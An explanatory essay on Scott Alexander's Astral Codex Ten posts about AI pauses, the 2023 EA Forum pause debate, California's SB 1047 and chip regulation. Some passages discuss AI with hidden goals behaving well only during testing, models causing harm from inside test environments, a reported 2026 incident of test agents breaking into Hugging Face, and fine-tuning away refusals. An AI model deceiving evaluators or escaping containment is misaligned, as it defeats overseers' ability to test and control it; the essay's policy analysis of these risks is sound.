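# Astral Codex Ten on AI pauses, SB 1047 and AI regulation

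## What is Astral Codex Ten, and which policy fights did it join?

Astral Codex Ten is the blog of Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who writes under his first and middle names. It mostly consists of long essays and book reviews on science, medicine, politics and philosophy. Since 2023 Alexander has also written there about whether and how governments should restrain the development of artificial intelligence. His posts have discussed a proposed pause in training large AI models, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed, American limits on selling chips to China, and most recently a plan for the United States and China to slow down together.

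Alexander studied philosophy before medicine, graduated from University College Cork's medical school in 2012 and did his residency in Michigan, according to the EA Forum's entry *Scott Alexander*. (The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good.) He first wrote under the name Yvain on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI, and started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, in February 2013. He took it down in June 2020 because he believed the New York Times was about to print his full name. In January 2021 he relaunched it as Astral Codex Ten on Substack, a newsletter platform, and gave his surname, Siskind. In the opening post, which LessWrong carried as *This was a triumph I'm making a note here, huge success*, he wrote that he had quit his day job to protect his coworkers from the fallout.

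The blog's readership is hard to measure, but Alexander reports subscriber figures once a year, when he asks for money. In Astral Codex Ten's *Subscrive Drive 2024 + Free Unlocked Posts*, he wrote that the blog was gaining about 20,000 unpaid subscribers a year and had lost about 500 paying ones on net. Thousands of people bought subscriptions at the launch, according to Astral Codex Ten's *2023 Subscription Drive Free Unlocked*. The paid total fell from 2022 until it began to level out around the time of Astral Codex Ten's *Subscrive Drive '25 + Free Unlocked Posts*. By comparison, the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the best-known call for an AI pause, had a little over 25,000 newsletter subscribers in total in March 2023, according to Akhil (2023), *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*. The blog has a large audience for essays of this length, though some subscribers may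 not read them.

Many of those readers already had partly formed views when they came to AI policy. Slate Star Codex and LessWrong were the two main gathering places of the rationalist community, a loose movement of people who want to reason better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong in 2009, had long warned that an AI more capable than humans might pursue goals its makers never intended, with fatal results. Effective altruists, who overlap heavily with the rationalists, took up the same worry. People in these circles argued about how likely the catastrophe was and what to do about it, but seldom about whether to take the question seriously. In 2023, Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. In a post that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) carried in June, he listed his AI beliefs in one place because someone had recently misread them.

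He uses "AI safety" to mean the long-term danger from superintelligence that is hostile or has the wrong goals. He classes bias and intellectual property as "AI ethics", and is much less supportive of laws about those issues.

### Compute, weights and alignment

An AI model such as GPT-4 is stored as a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, computers repeatedly adjust these numbers until the model's output fits its training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

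The totals are hard to picture. Take 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performed 10^15 operations per second would need roughly 3,200 years to get through them, and ten thousand such chips, never idle, would need almost four months. (Confusingly, people also use "FLOPS" for operations per second, which is a speed. A compute threshold, the line above which a law's duties apply, counts the total.)

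Lawmakers might write a law around such a number mainly because an outsider can estimate compute before a model exists, and compute partly predicts how capable the model will be. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander called compute the primary influence on a model's quality. He estimated that ten times as much compute gives a lead of one to two years, or half to one generation, where GPT-4 to GPT-5 is one generation. These are rules of thumb, and clever training methods can make a model better than its compute would predict.

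A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the largest scale yet trained. People debating a pause in 2023, for example, meant any model trained with more compute than GPT-4. Because the largest models keep growing, a fixed compute threshold that covers only them in one year will cover ordinary models a few years later.

Developers can fine-tune an existing model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training, but it can change a model more than one would expect. Alexander described an example in a later post, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) also carried. Owain Evans and colleagues trained a previously well-behaved model to write insecure computer code. The model then began to suggest that a bored user try random expired medicines, and it named Hitler when asked for its favourite historical figure.

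Fine-tuning matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A company that publishes its model's weights gives up the ability to monitor users, refuse some requests or withdraw the model, because every downloader has a copy and can fine-tune the refusals away. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander noted that most open-weight models were Chinese by 2026 and that the newest cost over $100 million to train.

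Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, even when the systems become more capable than the people checking them. Researchers disagree about how well it is going. Some are encouraged that chatbots can learn to refuse to make racist remarks. Others answer that a model could behave nicely towards the people with power over it and still have quite different goals.

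### The open letter of March 2023

The first policy fight that concerns the blog began with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly.

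Labs and independent experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also cited OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and wrote, "That point is now".

Its last third gets less attention but looks the most like later policy. It lists measures for policymakers: regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research. California legislators later fought over liability and audits. In 2026, the tracking of computing power became the most disputed part of the plan for a US-China slowdown.

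On 31 March, the Future of Life Institute responded to people who had read the letter as a demand to stop AI altogether. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that the pause would not affect other research or products already on the market. The FAQ uses the phrase "larger than GPT-4", while the letter uses "more powerful than GPT-4". These are different tests, and an outsider would have struggled to apply either because OpenAI had published neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute.

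The institute's page shows 31,810 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers and the founder of a large AI institute in Quebec, signed on 29 March along with hundreds of others, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

No such pause followed. Sixteen months later, Goldman (2024) mentioned in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that OpenAI was working on GPT-5. In October 2023, Alexander called the letter a "watered-down compromise" that people signed to show support for various stronger positions. As evidence, he cited a debate on pausing AI among people who all thought AI was dangerous. Many of them had signed the letter, but the organisers could not find anyone to defend a six-month pause. In September 2025, the institute went further and published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence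 until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The same page shows 134,015 signatures for the statement, over four times as many as for the letter.

### From the letter to the chip rules

The debate Alexander was describing took place on the EA Forum in September 2023. The argument moved to California's legislature five months later, when Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill that would require developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers and guard against those dangers.

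| Date | Event | On the blog |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter | |
| September 2023 | Debate on pausing AI at the EA Forum | A summary of the debate, the following month |
| February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 | A short explanation of the bill, while the state senate is considering it |
| May 2024 | The state senate passes the bill, 32–1 | |
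| August 2024 | The bill passes the legislature | |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes it | The supporters' account of the fight, after the veto |
| 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, a later safety bill by Wiener | |
| November 2025 | | A post on safety rules and the race with China |
| July 2026 | | A post in defence of chip regulation |

The fight over SB 1047 was bitter, despite the lopsided votes. The state assembly passed the bill by 48 to 16, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047*. Venture capital firms, start-ups and well-known researchers campaigned against it, and Wiener told Goldman that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". Bengio supported this bill as well. When Newsom vetoed it, he objected that it focused only on the largest and most expensive models, as Strange Loop Canon's *AI bill vetoed whats next* quoted that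 day. The next year he signed SB 53, and Wiener discussed the lessons of the earlier defeat with two legal scholars in Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025), *Scaling Laws*.

The table leaves out a good deal of what Alexander wrote on the subject between the dated posts. Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* (2026) lists "Every Debate On Pausing AI" and a photo-essay on a protest by the campaign group PauseAI, both from early 2026.

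### Reporting, explaining, campaigning

Alexander wrote these posts in quite different roles, and how much a reader should trust a claim depends on the role in which he made it.

In 2023 Scott Alexander was mostly reporting on the debate over an AI pause. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, he sorted the opinions in an EA Forum debate into five groups and kept most of his own for a separate section at the end. Holly Elmore, who was leading protests for a pause, wrote to him that he had taken one of his main distinctions "too much from the opponents", and that people like her mostly wanted a long pause in which regulation or alignment research might or might not succeed. He printed her complaint under the post with objections from two other participants, so readers can check his summary against their responses.

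Astral Codex Ten's first post on SB 1047, *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, explained the bill second-hand. Alexander began by admitting that he distrusted the California senate. He had also seen people on Twitter claim that the bill would ban open-source AI, or all AI. He changed his mind because of Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had analyzed the proposal at length, starting with *On the Proposed California SB 1047*. Alexander relayed the finding that it was "actually a pretty good bill" and that its critics had misrepresented it. The post is a useful quick summary, but it relies on another blogger's reading of the bill, so checking its conclusions requires the legal text itself.

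After the veto, Alexander explicitly took a side in the Astral Codex Ten post *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*. Except for one anecdote, its content came from anonymous supporters of the bill, so readers cannot judge who was talking or what they had at stake. The anecdote, the only part of the story to which Alexander claimed a personal connection, is about a woman who explained AI risk to a state senator. She worked out her pitch in the car on the way there and learned some months later that he had been thinking hard about how to help.

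By the time of the China post, Alexander was writing "we" for the safety movement and forecasting what it would ask for if it won the current round. In the chips post he went further and defended a plan he had helped to make. Plan A is the AI Futures Project's 2026 proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #176 Part 2*, names Alexander as one of the people who worked on it. His estimates of what the plan would cost therefore deserve close scrutiny. He does concede points that a pure campaigner would have left out. He agrees that the plan would ban the training of new open-weight models, considers this a real loss of freedom, and is less confident than his co-workers that their remedy for it would work.

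## What kinds of AI pause did the blog distinguish in 2023?

Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted the EA Forum's debate on pausing AI in September 2023. Forecasters, activists and researchers published essays over about ten days. In his summary on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander listed five options: a simple pause, a surgical pause, a regulatory pause, a total stop and no pause.

By his account, everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed widely about how dangerous. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, wrote that he would not be surprised if most advanced AIs turned out more ethical than most people, because companies want to sell good products. Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argued that alignment was going well, and in the comments she put the risk of an existential catastrophe from alignment failure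 at 1–2%. Other participants thought such a catastrophe was the default outcome. Much of the disagreement about pausing came from these different views of the risk.

The participants also meant different things by "pause". David Manheim wrote an opening essay intended to frame the debate, and others saw a draft. Barnett wrote about a different proposal, and later said West had told him he didn't need to respond to Manheim's essay. Alexander noticed that most people "posted their manifesto and went home". Most of the real argument happened in the comments under Belrose's essay.

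They did roughly agree that in a successful pause, governments would ban new frontier models and track advanced chips to enforce the ban. Work on smaller models could continue, perhaps under a regulator.

| Option | When the halt starts | When it ends | Who enforces it | Who defended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Now | After six months or another fixed term | The labs, or governments if the labs refuse | Nobody |
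| Surgical pause | Just before AI becomes dangerous | Before rivals catch up | The leading lab alone, or better, several labs and governments | An anonymous researcher at an AI lab |
| Regulatory pause | Now or soon | When an agency can check new models | National regulators | David Manheim, Thomas Larsen |
| Total stop | Now or soon | No planned date | Governments, by treaty or by force | Rob Bensinger, Holly Elmore |
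| No pause | – | – | – | Nora Belrose |

### The simple pause

The open letter of March 2023 had asked for a simple pause of six months. Alexander gave two reasons why the debaters thought this was useless. First, labs would probably spend more than six months preparing their next big training run anyway, so the pause might not stop anything. This was a reasonable guess, given how long OpenAI took to develop GPT-5. Second, everyone would be back where they started when the pause ended.

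They might even be worse off, because of a compute overhang. AI improves partly because researchers find better training methods and partly because chips get faster and cheaper. A pause on large training runs would slow the research a little, but chips would keep improving, so the same budget would buy more computing power by the end of the pause. The labs would then all start training at once and skip the intermediate models they would otherwise have built and tested. Alexander, like most of the debaters, thought gradual progress was safer, because people can find and fix problems in a weak model before they build a strong one.

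How big would the jump be? Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would continue to double every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. That makes hardware 16 times better after ten years and 256 times better after twenty. But over six months, the same rate gives an improvement of only about 15%, far short of the tenfold increase in Alexander's rule of thumb for a lead of a year or two. So the overhang is a serious objection to a ten-year pause and a weak one to the pause that the letter asked for. (Companies could also keep buying chips and building data centres during a pause, which would make the overhang larger than these figures suggest.)

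Elmore, who supported a pause, worried about a similar problem with algorithms. If a law limits compute but researchers keep improving their methods, the first large training run after the limit ends could produce a model much more capable than anyone expects. She suggested that regulators might raise the limit in small scheduled steps. Belrose agreed that a gradual end would be better but doubted governments would manage one. Even if they did, the hardware labs could legally use would still grow faster than without a pause.

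The other danger of a simple pause is that the labs that stop lose some of their lead. If American labs are two years ahead of Chinese ones and only the American labs stop for six months, their lead shrinks to eighteen months, and they gain only whatever safety research they did in the meantime. The same thing can happen within one country, since the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey. This objection applies only when some rivals don't pause, whereas an overhang could build up even if the whole world stopped together.

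Alexander weighed these drawbacks against the extra time a pause would give for alignment research and political preparation. He thought a simple pause would use this time badly. Alignment researchers learn more from advanced models, so they would rather have the six months later. Politicians would need a plan for using the time.

### The surgical pause

A surgical pause tries to use the leading lab's head start when it does the most good. The lab keeps going until it is about to create dangerous AI, then stops and works on safety for as long as its lead allows. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which the West has reached this point and China is two years behind. The right length for the pause seems to be 1.9999 years, which gives researchers nearly two extra years and still lets the West finish first.

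It would finish first by about 53 minutes. Alexander knew that nobody could measure a lead this precisely and wrote that supporters of the idea would want to be very conservative. The table shows what happens if the planners believe the lead is two years but are wrong by a year in either direction. It assumes the rival advances at a steady speed and never pauses.

| Length of the pause | Rival really one year behind | Rival really two years behind | Rival really three years behind |
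|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9999 years | Rival ahead by about a year | Leader ahead by less than an hour | Leader ahead by about a year |
| One year | Level | Leader ahead by one year | Leader ahead by two years |
| Six months | Leader ahead by six months | Leader ahead by eighteen months | Leader ahead by two and a half years |

If the planners overestimate the lead by a year, they lose the race by a year, whereas underestimating it by the same amount only means doing less safety research than they could have. With this much uncertainty, the longest pause that is sure to preserve the lead is slightly less than one year, or half the length in the original example. A rival that saw the leader stop might well work harder or steal the leader's model.

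Choosing when to start is just as difficult. A lab that pauses too early uses up its lead studying weaker models, and one that pauses too late has already built the dangerous one. Elmore objected that nobody knows at what point models become dangerous, and that a pause just before that point leaves no room for error, because if someone breaks it, the next step might be superintelligence. Winning political support for a pause also takes an unknown number of years, so activists can't expect to time one to the month.

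Zach Stein-Perlman, whose comments Alexander used for this part of the summary, added another risk by email. The United States might begin a pause, then end it early because China was catching up. It would then have lost part of its lead and would also get the sudden jump from the overhang.

Alexander credited some of the strategy to an essay by an anonymous researcher at a major AI lab, but the researcher proposed a conditional pause, which starts when a model reaches a certain score on tests of dangerous abilities. For example, a lab might have to stop once its model could do 80% of the subtasks involved in copying itself and surviving on its own, with 80% reliability. The lab could resume when it had good evidence that the model wouldn't cause the harm in question. Nobody would have to guess the date in advance, and the size of the lead wouldn't set the length of the pause. The proposal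 would depend on the tests measuring the right abilities.

AI companies were already adopting something like this. The EA Forum's page *AI moratorium* lists a post from 14 October 2023 called "RSPs are pauses done right". An RSP, or responsible scaling policy, is a company's commitment to hold back if its models become dangerous before its safeguards are ready. Alexander mentioned that OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind had promised to slow down when the time was right, "with varying levels of believability".

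### The regulatory pause

A regulatory pause lasts until a government agency is ready to check new frontier models. Alexander took the idea mostly from Manheim, who suggested an agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. The agency would quickly approve small models and trivial new uses of existing ones, but it would examine frontier models closely, for instance by asking them to hack into computers or copy themselves. Countries that agreed to cooperate, or that set up their own regulators, would not face export bans.

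Many of Alexander's readers distrust regulators, so he passed on the supporters' reply that regulation fails predictably. It usually prevents the bad things, but also many good ones. The FDA makes approval so expensive that few new medicines appear each year. Alexander thought that hundreds of thousands of people die because of the delays, but the medicines are mostly safe. San Francisco almost never allows new housing, which leaves thousands of people homeless, but the city doesn't have an epidemic of bad new houses. If AI regulators behaved the same way, progress would slow enormously or stop. This would be a terrible deal if the worst AI could do was produce more spam, but a good one if it might kill everyone.

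His third example was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He wrote that the country had not had a major nuclear accident since the commission was created in 1975, and that the commission had kept any plant from being built until July 2023. Neither claim is quite right. A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, which is still the most serious accident at an American commercial plant. Utilities also went on finishing plants they had started earlier, which fits Barnett's statement that nuclear capacity has been flat since 1990. The general pattern still holds, because American utilities mostly stopped starting new reactors.

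The larger problem is that regulators might not be able to detect dangerous AIs. Unlike a reactor, an AI with hidden goals might behave better during an inspection if it understood that people would only release it after it passed a test. Suppose that ten models out of a hundred are dangerous but behave exactly like the safe ones during testing. A regulator that approves fifty models will let through about five dangerous ones, and a much stricter regulator that approves ten will let through about one. In both cases, about one approved model in ten is dangerous. Strictness reduces the number of approvals, but it can't make the approved models any safer unless the tests can tell dangerous models from safe ones. The regulator could refuse every model, but that would be a total stop in that country.

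Barnett had a different worry about the same problem. Nobody knows how to prove that an AI isn't hiding its intentions, so a law that required such proof might block new models for decades. Deceptive AI could therefore make a regulatory pause useless if the agency approves models that pass its tests, or make it last for decades if the agency waits for proof.

Alexander also mentioned AIs so powerful that they could do harm from inside the testing facility. Someone who expects such AIs has little reason to set up an agency to test them.

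### The total stop

People who expect AIs to fool regulators, or who think that even testing them is too dangerous, tend to want a total stop. Alexander's main example was Rob Bensinger. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Bensinger (2023) agreed with Manheim that the world needed a multinational agreement to pause large training runs, but he was more pessimistic. He argued largely from the belief that smarter-than-human AI would almost certainly kill everyone if anyone built it soon, in which case it would hardly matter who won the race.

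Alexander found it hard to imagine a total stop that worked for more than a few years, though he allowed that it might gain a few decades. Countries outside the agreement would continue developing AI and eventually make good enough chips. Training methods would improve and ordinary computers would get faster in participating countries. At some point, people could train a dangerous model on laptops, and governments would have to restrict laptops or give up on the pause.

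Barnett thought it would eventually be possible to train a human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, which cost around a million dollars in 2023. In his example, an international ban on chip-making raises the price of computing by 1,000%. The price has halved every two to three years since 1945, so if progress continued, it would return to its old level in about seven to ten years. Algorithms might improve even faster, and Barnett cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance in computer vision halves every nine months. If this held for ten years, the same result would take about a ten-thousandth of the compute. The anonymous lab researcher replied that governments could also ban AI research and hardware improvements, and that this would be much easier than running a global police state.

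Barnett was mainly interested in what would happen if a pause lasted. He gave a 10–50% chance that society would impose restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. He saw three ways to get there:

- Governments could write a long ban into law, as many have done with human cloning.
- They could keep extending a temporary one. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close all its plants.
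- They could leave AI legal and regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it.

An overhang would make any of these pauses harder to end. The longer a pause lasts, the bigger the jump when it stops, so a government might keep extending it for fear of the jump.

Barnett believed that keeping up such a pause for more than a few decades would require something like a worldwide police state. He drew a comparison with tax havens, which governments agree are bad and have tried to get rid of, even though each small country gains by being one. He argued that the gains from defecting on an AI ban would be far larger. He also objected that a pause would delay cures and wealth. One commenter answered that states would much rather give up on a pause than accept totalitarianism, so campaigning for a pause would hardly increase the risk of totalitarianism. Barnett thought this was too confident, since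 about a quarter of the world's people already live in closed autocracies.

The Astral Codex Ten summary makes Barnett sound more hostile to pausing than he was. Alexander wrote that Barnett saw the danger of an indefinite pause as a strong argument against most forms of pause. But Barnett limited his case to long pauses and said he was "quite uncertain about the costs and benefits" of a brief one. Alexander also repeated Barnett's examples of temporary bans that became permanent, such as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests. He left out the examples of bans that ended quickly: the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research (experiments that can make viruses more dangerous) and the FDA's partial halt to genetic screening in 2013. Together, the examples don't show that a pause would tend to become permanent.

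### No pause

Belrose thought a pause would do harm mainly by making alignment research worse, increasing the chance of a sudden jump in capabilities, and pushing AI development underground or into countries with weaker rules.

She argued that alignment research needs feedback, because engineers rarely get a complicated system right on the first try and have to watch it fail, fix it and try again. If progress is gradual, each AI is only slightly stronger than the last, and researchers can use the old one to help check the new one. A pause would leave them with nothing stronger than GPT-4, which she thought people could already align pretty well. She cited the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general AI to experiment on and mostly wrote theory, much of which she thought was useless or misleading. The comparison is a bit unfair to a pause in 2023, since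 researchers would still have had GPT-4, which was much more useful to study than anything available before 2020.

She was also optimistic because neural networks are "white boxes", meaning that developers can read and change every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a human brain. Training calculates how to adjust each number to improve the model's performance. Belrose argued that a secret plan to kill people wouldn't help a model get good ratings, so training would almost surely remove it. Commenters replied that training also rewards planning and gathering knowledge, and that a good enough planner might decide for itself that power was useful. Later evidence gives some reason to doubt her view that developers can easily predict which values a model will learn. For example, when Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, it also changed in ways that had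 nothing to do with code.

Then she listed ten things that would go wrong in practice. Some of them concern work that moves elsewhere:

- Illegal labs would operate inside the pausing countries and rent computers abroad.
- The least cautious researchers would join foreign labs, perhaps without leaving home.
- Governments that hadn't paused would invest heavily to get ahead.

She expected others to come from the rules themselves:

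- Safety researchers would need official permission for their experiments.
- Legal labs would find loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, for example by using fewer parameters than GPT-4 more efficiently.
- The pause would get harder to enforce as hardware became cheaper and smaller.

The rest are political:

- The decision to end the pause would turn into a culture war.
- Countries that paused would be tempted to attack countries that didn't. (She quoted Yudkowsky, who had written that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.)
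- The pausing countries would also fight among themselves about when to stop.
- Progress elsewhere would set a deadline, and as it approached, governments would come under pressure to end the pause all at once.

Alexander reproduced this list in full but shortened its introductory sentence, writing that "[A pause]" would have these effects. Belrose had written about a pause by "one or more Western countries" while the rest of the world continued. Half of her ten predictions directly involve countries outside the pause, so they have little bearing on a worldwide one.

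Belrose also argued against a worldwide pause, in comments that Alexander reported. She thought it was very unlikely to happen and would be bad if it did, because it would need a global authority that might become a permanent tyranny. She put the chance of tyranny at 30–40% if efforts to stop AI worked, and the risk from misaligned AI at 1–2%. On those estimates, a global pause looks far worse than the risk it is meant to prevent. Manheim objected that "working" could mean anything from an armed world body that controls chip production to an ordinary treaty with inspections. Most of the disagreement is about which of these a pause would require, and Belrose thought it would very likely be closer to the world body.

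### How well do the categories fit?

Elmore complained about the distinction between a mere pause and a regulatory pause, and her own essay supports her complaint. She wanted a global, indefinite pause on frontier models until it was safe to continue, and she expected activists to achieve it by changing public opinion. If neither regulation nor alignment research succeeded, the pause would continue, and people would at least stay alive. Her proposal therefore combined the long halt of a total stop, the new rules of a regulatory pause and the extra research time of a surgical pause.

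Alexander's categories make these into rival plans. This helps clarify what each plan needs to succeed, but it makes activists look as if they hadn't thought about a pause's purpose. Elmore also objected that Alexander treated continued AI development as the default, and asked him to consider that nobody may ever solve alignment.

Manheim's proposal doesn't fit the summary neatly either. He wanted governments to begin by monitoring computing power, enforcing existing laws on AI systems and committing to an international regime, and he pointed out that none of these steps was a pause. A moratorium on the most dangerous models would follow, and strict limits on any AI that nobody could show to be safe would be permanent. In the summary, labs might stop only until the agency opens. He accused Belrose of attacking a straw man because she had criticised a temporary pause by a few countries, when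 he was proposing a pause as a step towards international regulation. She answered that calling it a step wouldn't make the next step happen.

Alexander put Quintin Pope outside the main argument, which seems right, because Pope thought AIs would be easy to control and was concerned about who would control them. But Alexander described Pope as seeing centralised power as the biggest threat from AI, whereas in his essay Pope gave preventing extreme centralisation as one of several goals. Pope also argued that a pause that applied equally to all the leading labs would probably spread power out, because smaller competitors could catch up, while a pause that applied to only half of them would help the other half pull ahead.

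*Deconfusing Pauses* divides the options more simply, by what they are meant to achieve. It separates a moratorium, which aims to prevent advanced AI for a long time, from measures that only slow it down. Slowing can work through ordinary regulation and doesn't necessarily need every country to agree, while a moratorium would take unprecedented cooperation. This division captures Elmore's position better than Alexander's five options do, but it leaves out when to pause, which was the point of the surgical pause.

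### What has changed since 2023

The debaters mostly assumed that officials could recognise a frontier model by its training compute, but Belrose was an exception. Besides the loophole for more efficient models, she noted that language models did better when they could brainstorm several answers and check their own work, so cheaper hardware would make even existing models stronger. This has become much more important. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, did better on hard problems when it spent more time on them, and labs now put a lot of effort into further training after a model has learned to predict text. An official who looks only at the size of the original training run could miss much of what makes a model capable. A ban on new runs above GPT-4's compute would also have left labs free to improve the models they already had.

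There is also new reason to doubt that labs can safely contain a model while they test it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (August 2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. These agents were far less capable than the world-ending AI that Alexander had in mind when he wrote about models escaping from a regulator's test environment. But the attack showed that an AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to cause trouble from inside a test environment, and an agency like Manheim's would have to run this sort of test.

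The attack also made a pause seem more likely to people in the field. That September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". But support for a pause still depends on the details, as it did in 2023. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, written after the attack, is by someone who favoured a pause but became warier of one after discussing it with a contributor to the group Anima Labs.

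## What did Alexander himself conclude about pausing, and does his reasoning hold?

Alexander gave his opinion of a pause mainly in the last part of his October 2023 summary. He had first written about slowing AI more than a year earlier, before ChatGPT existed, and people were still arguing about what he had meant.

### The post of August 2022

"Why Not Slow AI Progress?" begins with an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Shell work on fossil fuel capabilities, Greenpeace works on fossil fuel safety, and they all go to the same parties. Alexander thought AI safety worked the same way. Two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, which were also the two biggest companies trying to make AI more powerful.

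Many people in AI safety believed their best chance was to delay superintelligence until somebody knew how to align it. Alexander asked why, then, they didn't treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies. He ruled out anything violent or illegal, which he thought would lose them all their support at once. But they could show mild disapproval of friends who took jobs making AI more capable, or they could campaign for regulation, which might help even if it was clumsy, as long as it held the industry back.

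He then went through the reasons why most of them did neither. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, summarised these reasons roughly as follows:

- Pressure from the safety movement would mostly slow American labs, and among those the friendliest and most careful ones. Reckless developers would get there first.
- An agreement to avoid such a race would have to include countries that are large, frightening and hard to talk to.
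- Campaigning against AI companies would betray people who were friends of the safety movement, and whose goodwill helped safety researchers get a hearing inside the labs.

So safety advocates who fight the companies might lose their access to them and gain only a few years. Alexander asked whether readers would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. The dates were only illustrative, but the example assumes that whatever stops OpenAI has no effect on Facebook. That is plausible if OpenAI is stopped by disapproval from friends, but much less plausible if it is stopped by a law, which would apply to both companies.

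When Alexander told AI policy people how hard an agreement with China sounded, they asked whether it was harder than aligning AI, and he conceded the point. Grace similarly complained that the people around her had spent a decade and a half trying to design a safe superintelligence, and then dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious.

She also listed valuable technologies that people had held back over safety or ethical concerns. By her account, the FDA banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year. Countries had barely pursued human cloning or genetic manipulation, despite having no explicit agreement, although she thought these would make a country more competitive. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a country that engineered its babies would wait about twenty years for the benefit, while a lead in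 AI might help within months. But her examples show that a profitable technology isn't inevitable.

Readers tended to take the post as Alexander's own case against slowing AI. Grace discussed it in a 2022 interview, part of which was titled "Contra Scott Alexander On Slowing Down AI Progress". Alexander replied that he had meant to give an overview of opinions. Scene Wiki's *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, a machine-made archive of the blog, reproduces this reply. By the following March, people were citing him as an authority. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 268*, two days before the date on the open letter, he asked them to stop and wrote, "I'm not against it". He explained that every few weeks somebody would write an essay saying that people should try to slow AI, with no specifics. Everyone would agree, and nothing would happen. He had hoped to get the discussion past that stage, but people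 had just started to blame him for the inaction.

It is therefore safer to read the 2022 post as a report on why the safety movement avoided a fight than as a recommendation. *What just happened?*, a later retrospective, criticises the whole community for being unwilling to challenge AI companies until recently, but mentions Alexander's early objection to OpenAI as one of the few exceptions before ChatGPT. In 2024, the fight over SB 1047 turned the disagreement with the companies into an open break.

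### The verdict of October 2023

In October 2023, Alexander wrote that he was "willing to consider trying a Regulatory or Surgical Pause". He wanted a strong pause if supporters could get several countries to cooperate, and otherwise a weaker one that wouldn't put America behind hostile countries. He thought this might be easier than it sounded, since China had so far only copied American advances. He didn't entirely trust the government to handle a pause correctly, but he would look at its plan before rejecting it.

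This verdict is cautious, and the arguments before it vary in strength. One is that a pause leading to a world dictatorship isn't much of a worry. When global treaties fail, it is usually because countries don't sign them or because the treaties don't work, as Astral Codex Ten illustrated with the Kyoto agreement on global warming. Many ordinary people dislike AI enough to support a ban, but they would turn against the ban once it interfered with their laptops and gaming computers.

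This only partly answers Belrose, whose 30–40% chance of tyranny applied to a world in which efforts to stop AI had worked. Alexander was saying that those efforts would probably fail first. Both could be right, in which case a strict worldwide pause is unlikely to produce a tyranny mainly because it is unlikely to happen. Manheim thought the choice was less stark, because most treaties do some good even when they fall short, and he said none had yet led to global tyranny. Gerald Monroe, a commenter, pointed to the countries that built nuclear weapons anyway, while Manheim pointed to those that would have built them without international cooperation. Manheim also cited the successful ban on CFCs, which destroy ozone. After the debate, he said Monroe had convinced him that a full moratorium would be harder than he had claimed.

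Alexander's point about negotiation is stronger. The common objection that China will never agree to a pause is no reason not to ask. Governments could start negotiating a treaty and sign it only if enough other countries joined. If China refused, America would have lost little except its diplomats' time. His one exception was that the talks might create irresistible political momentum to sign even a bad treaty. His argument works well for a treaty but doesn't help a lab or a country decide whether to pause alone.

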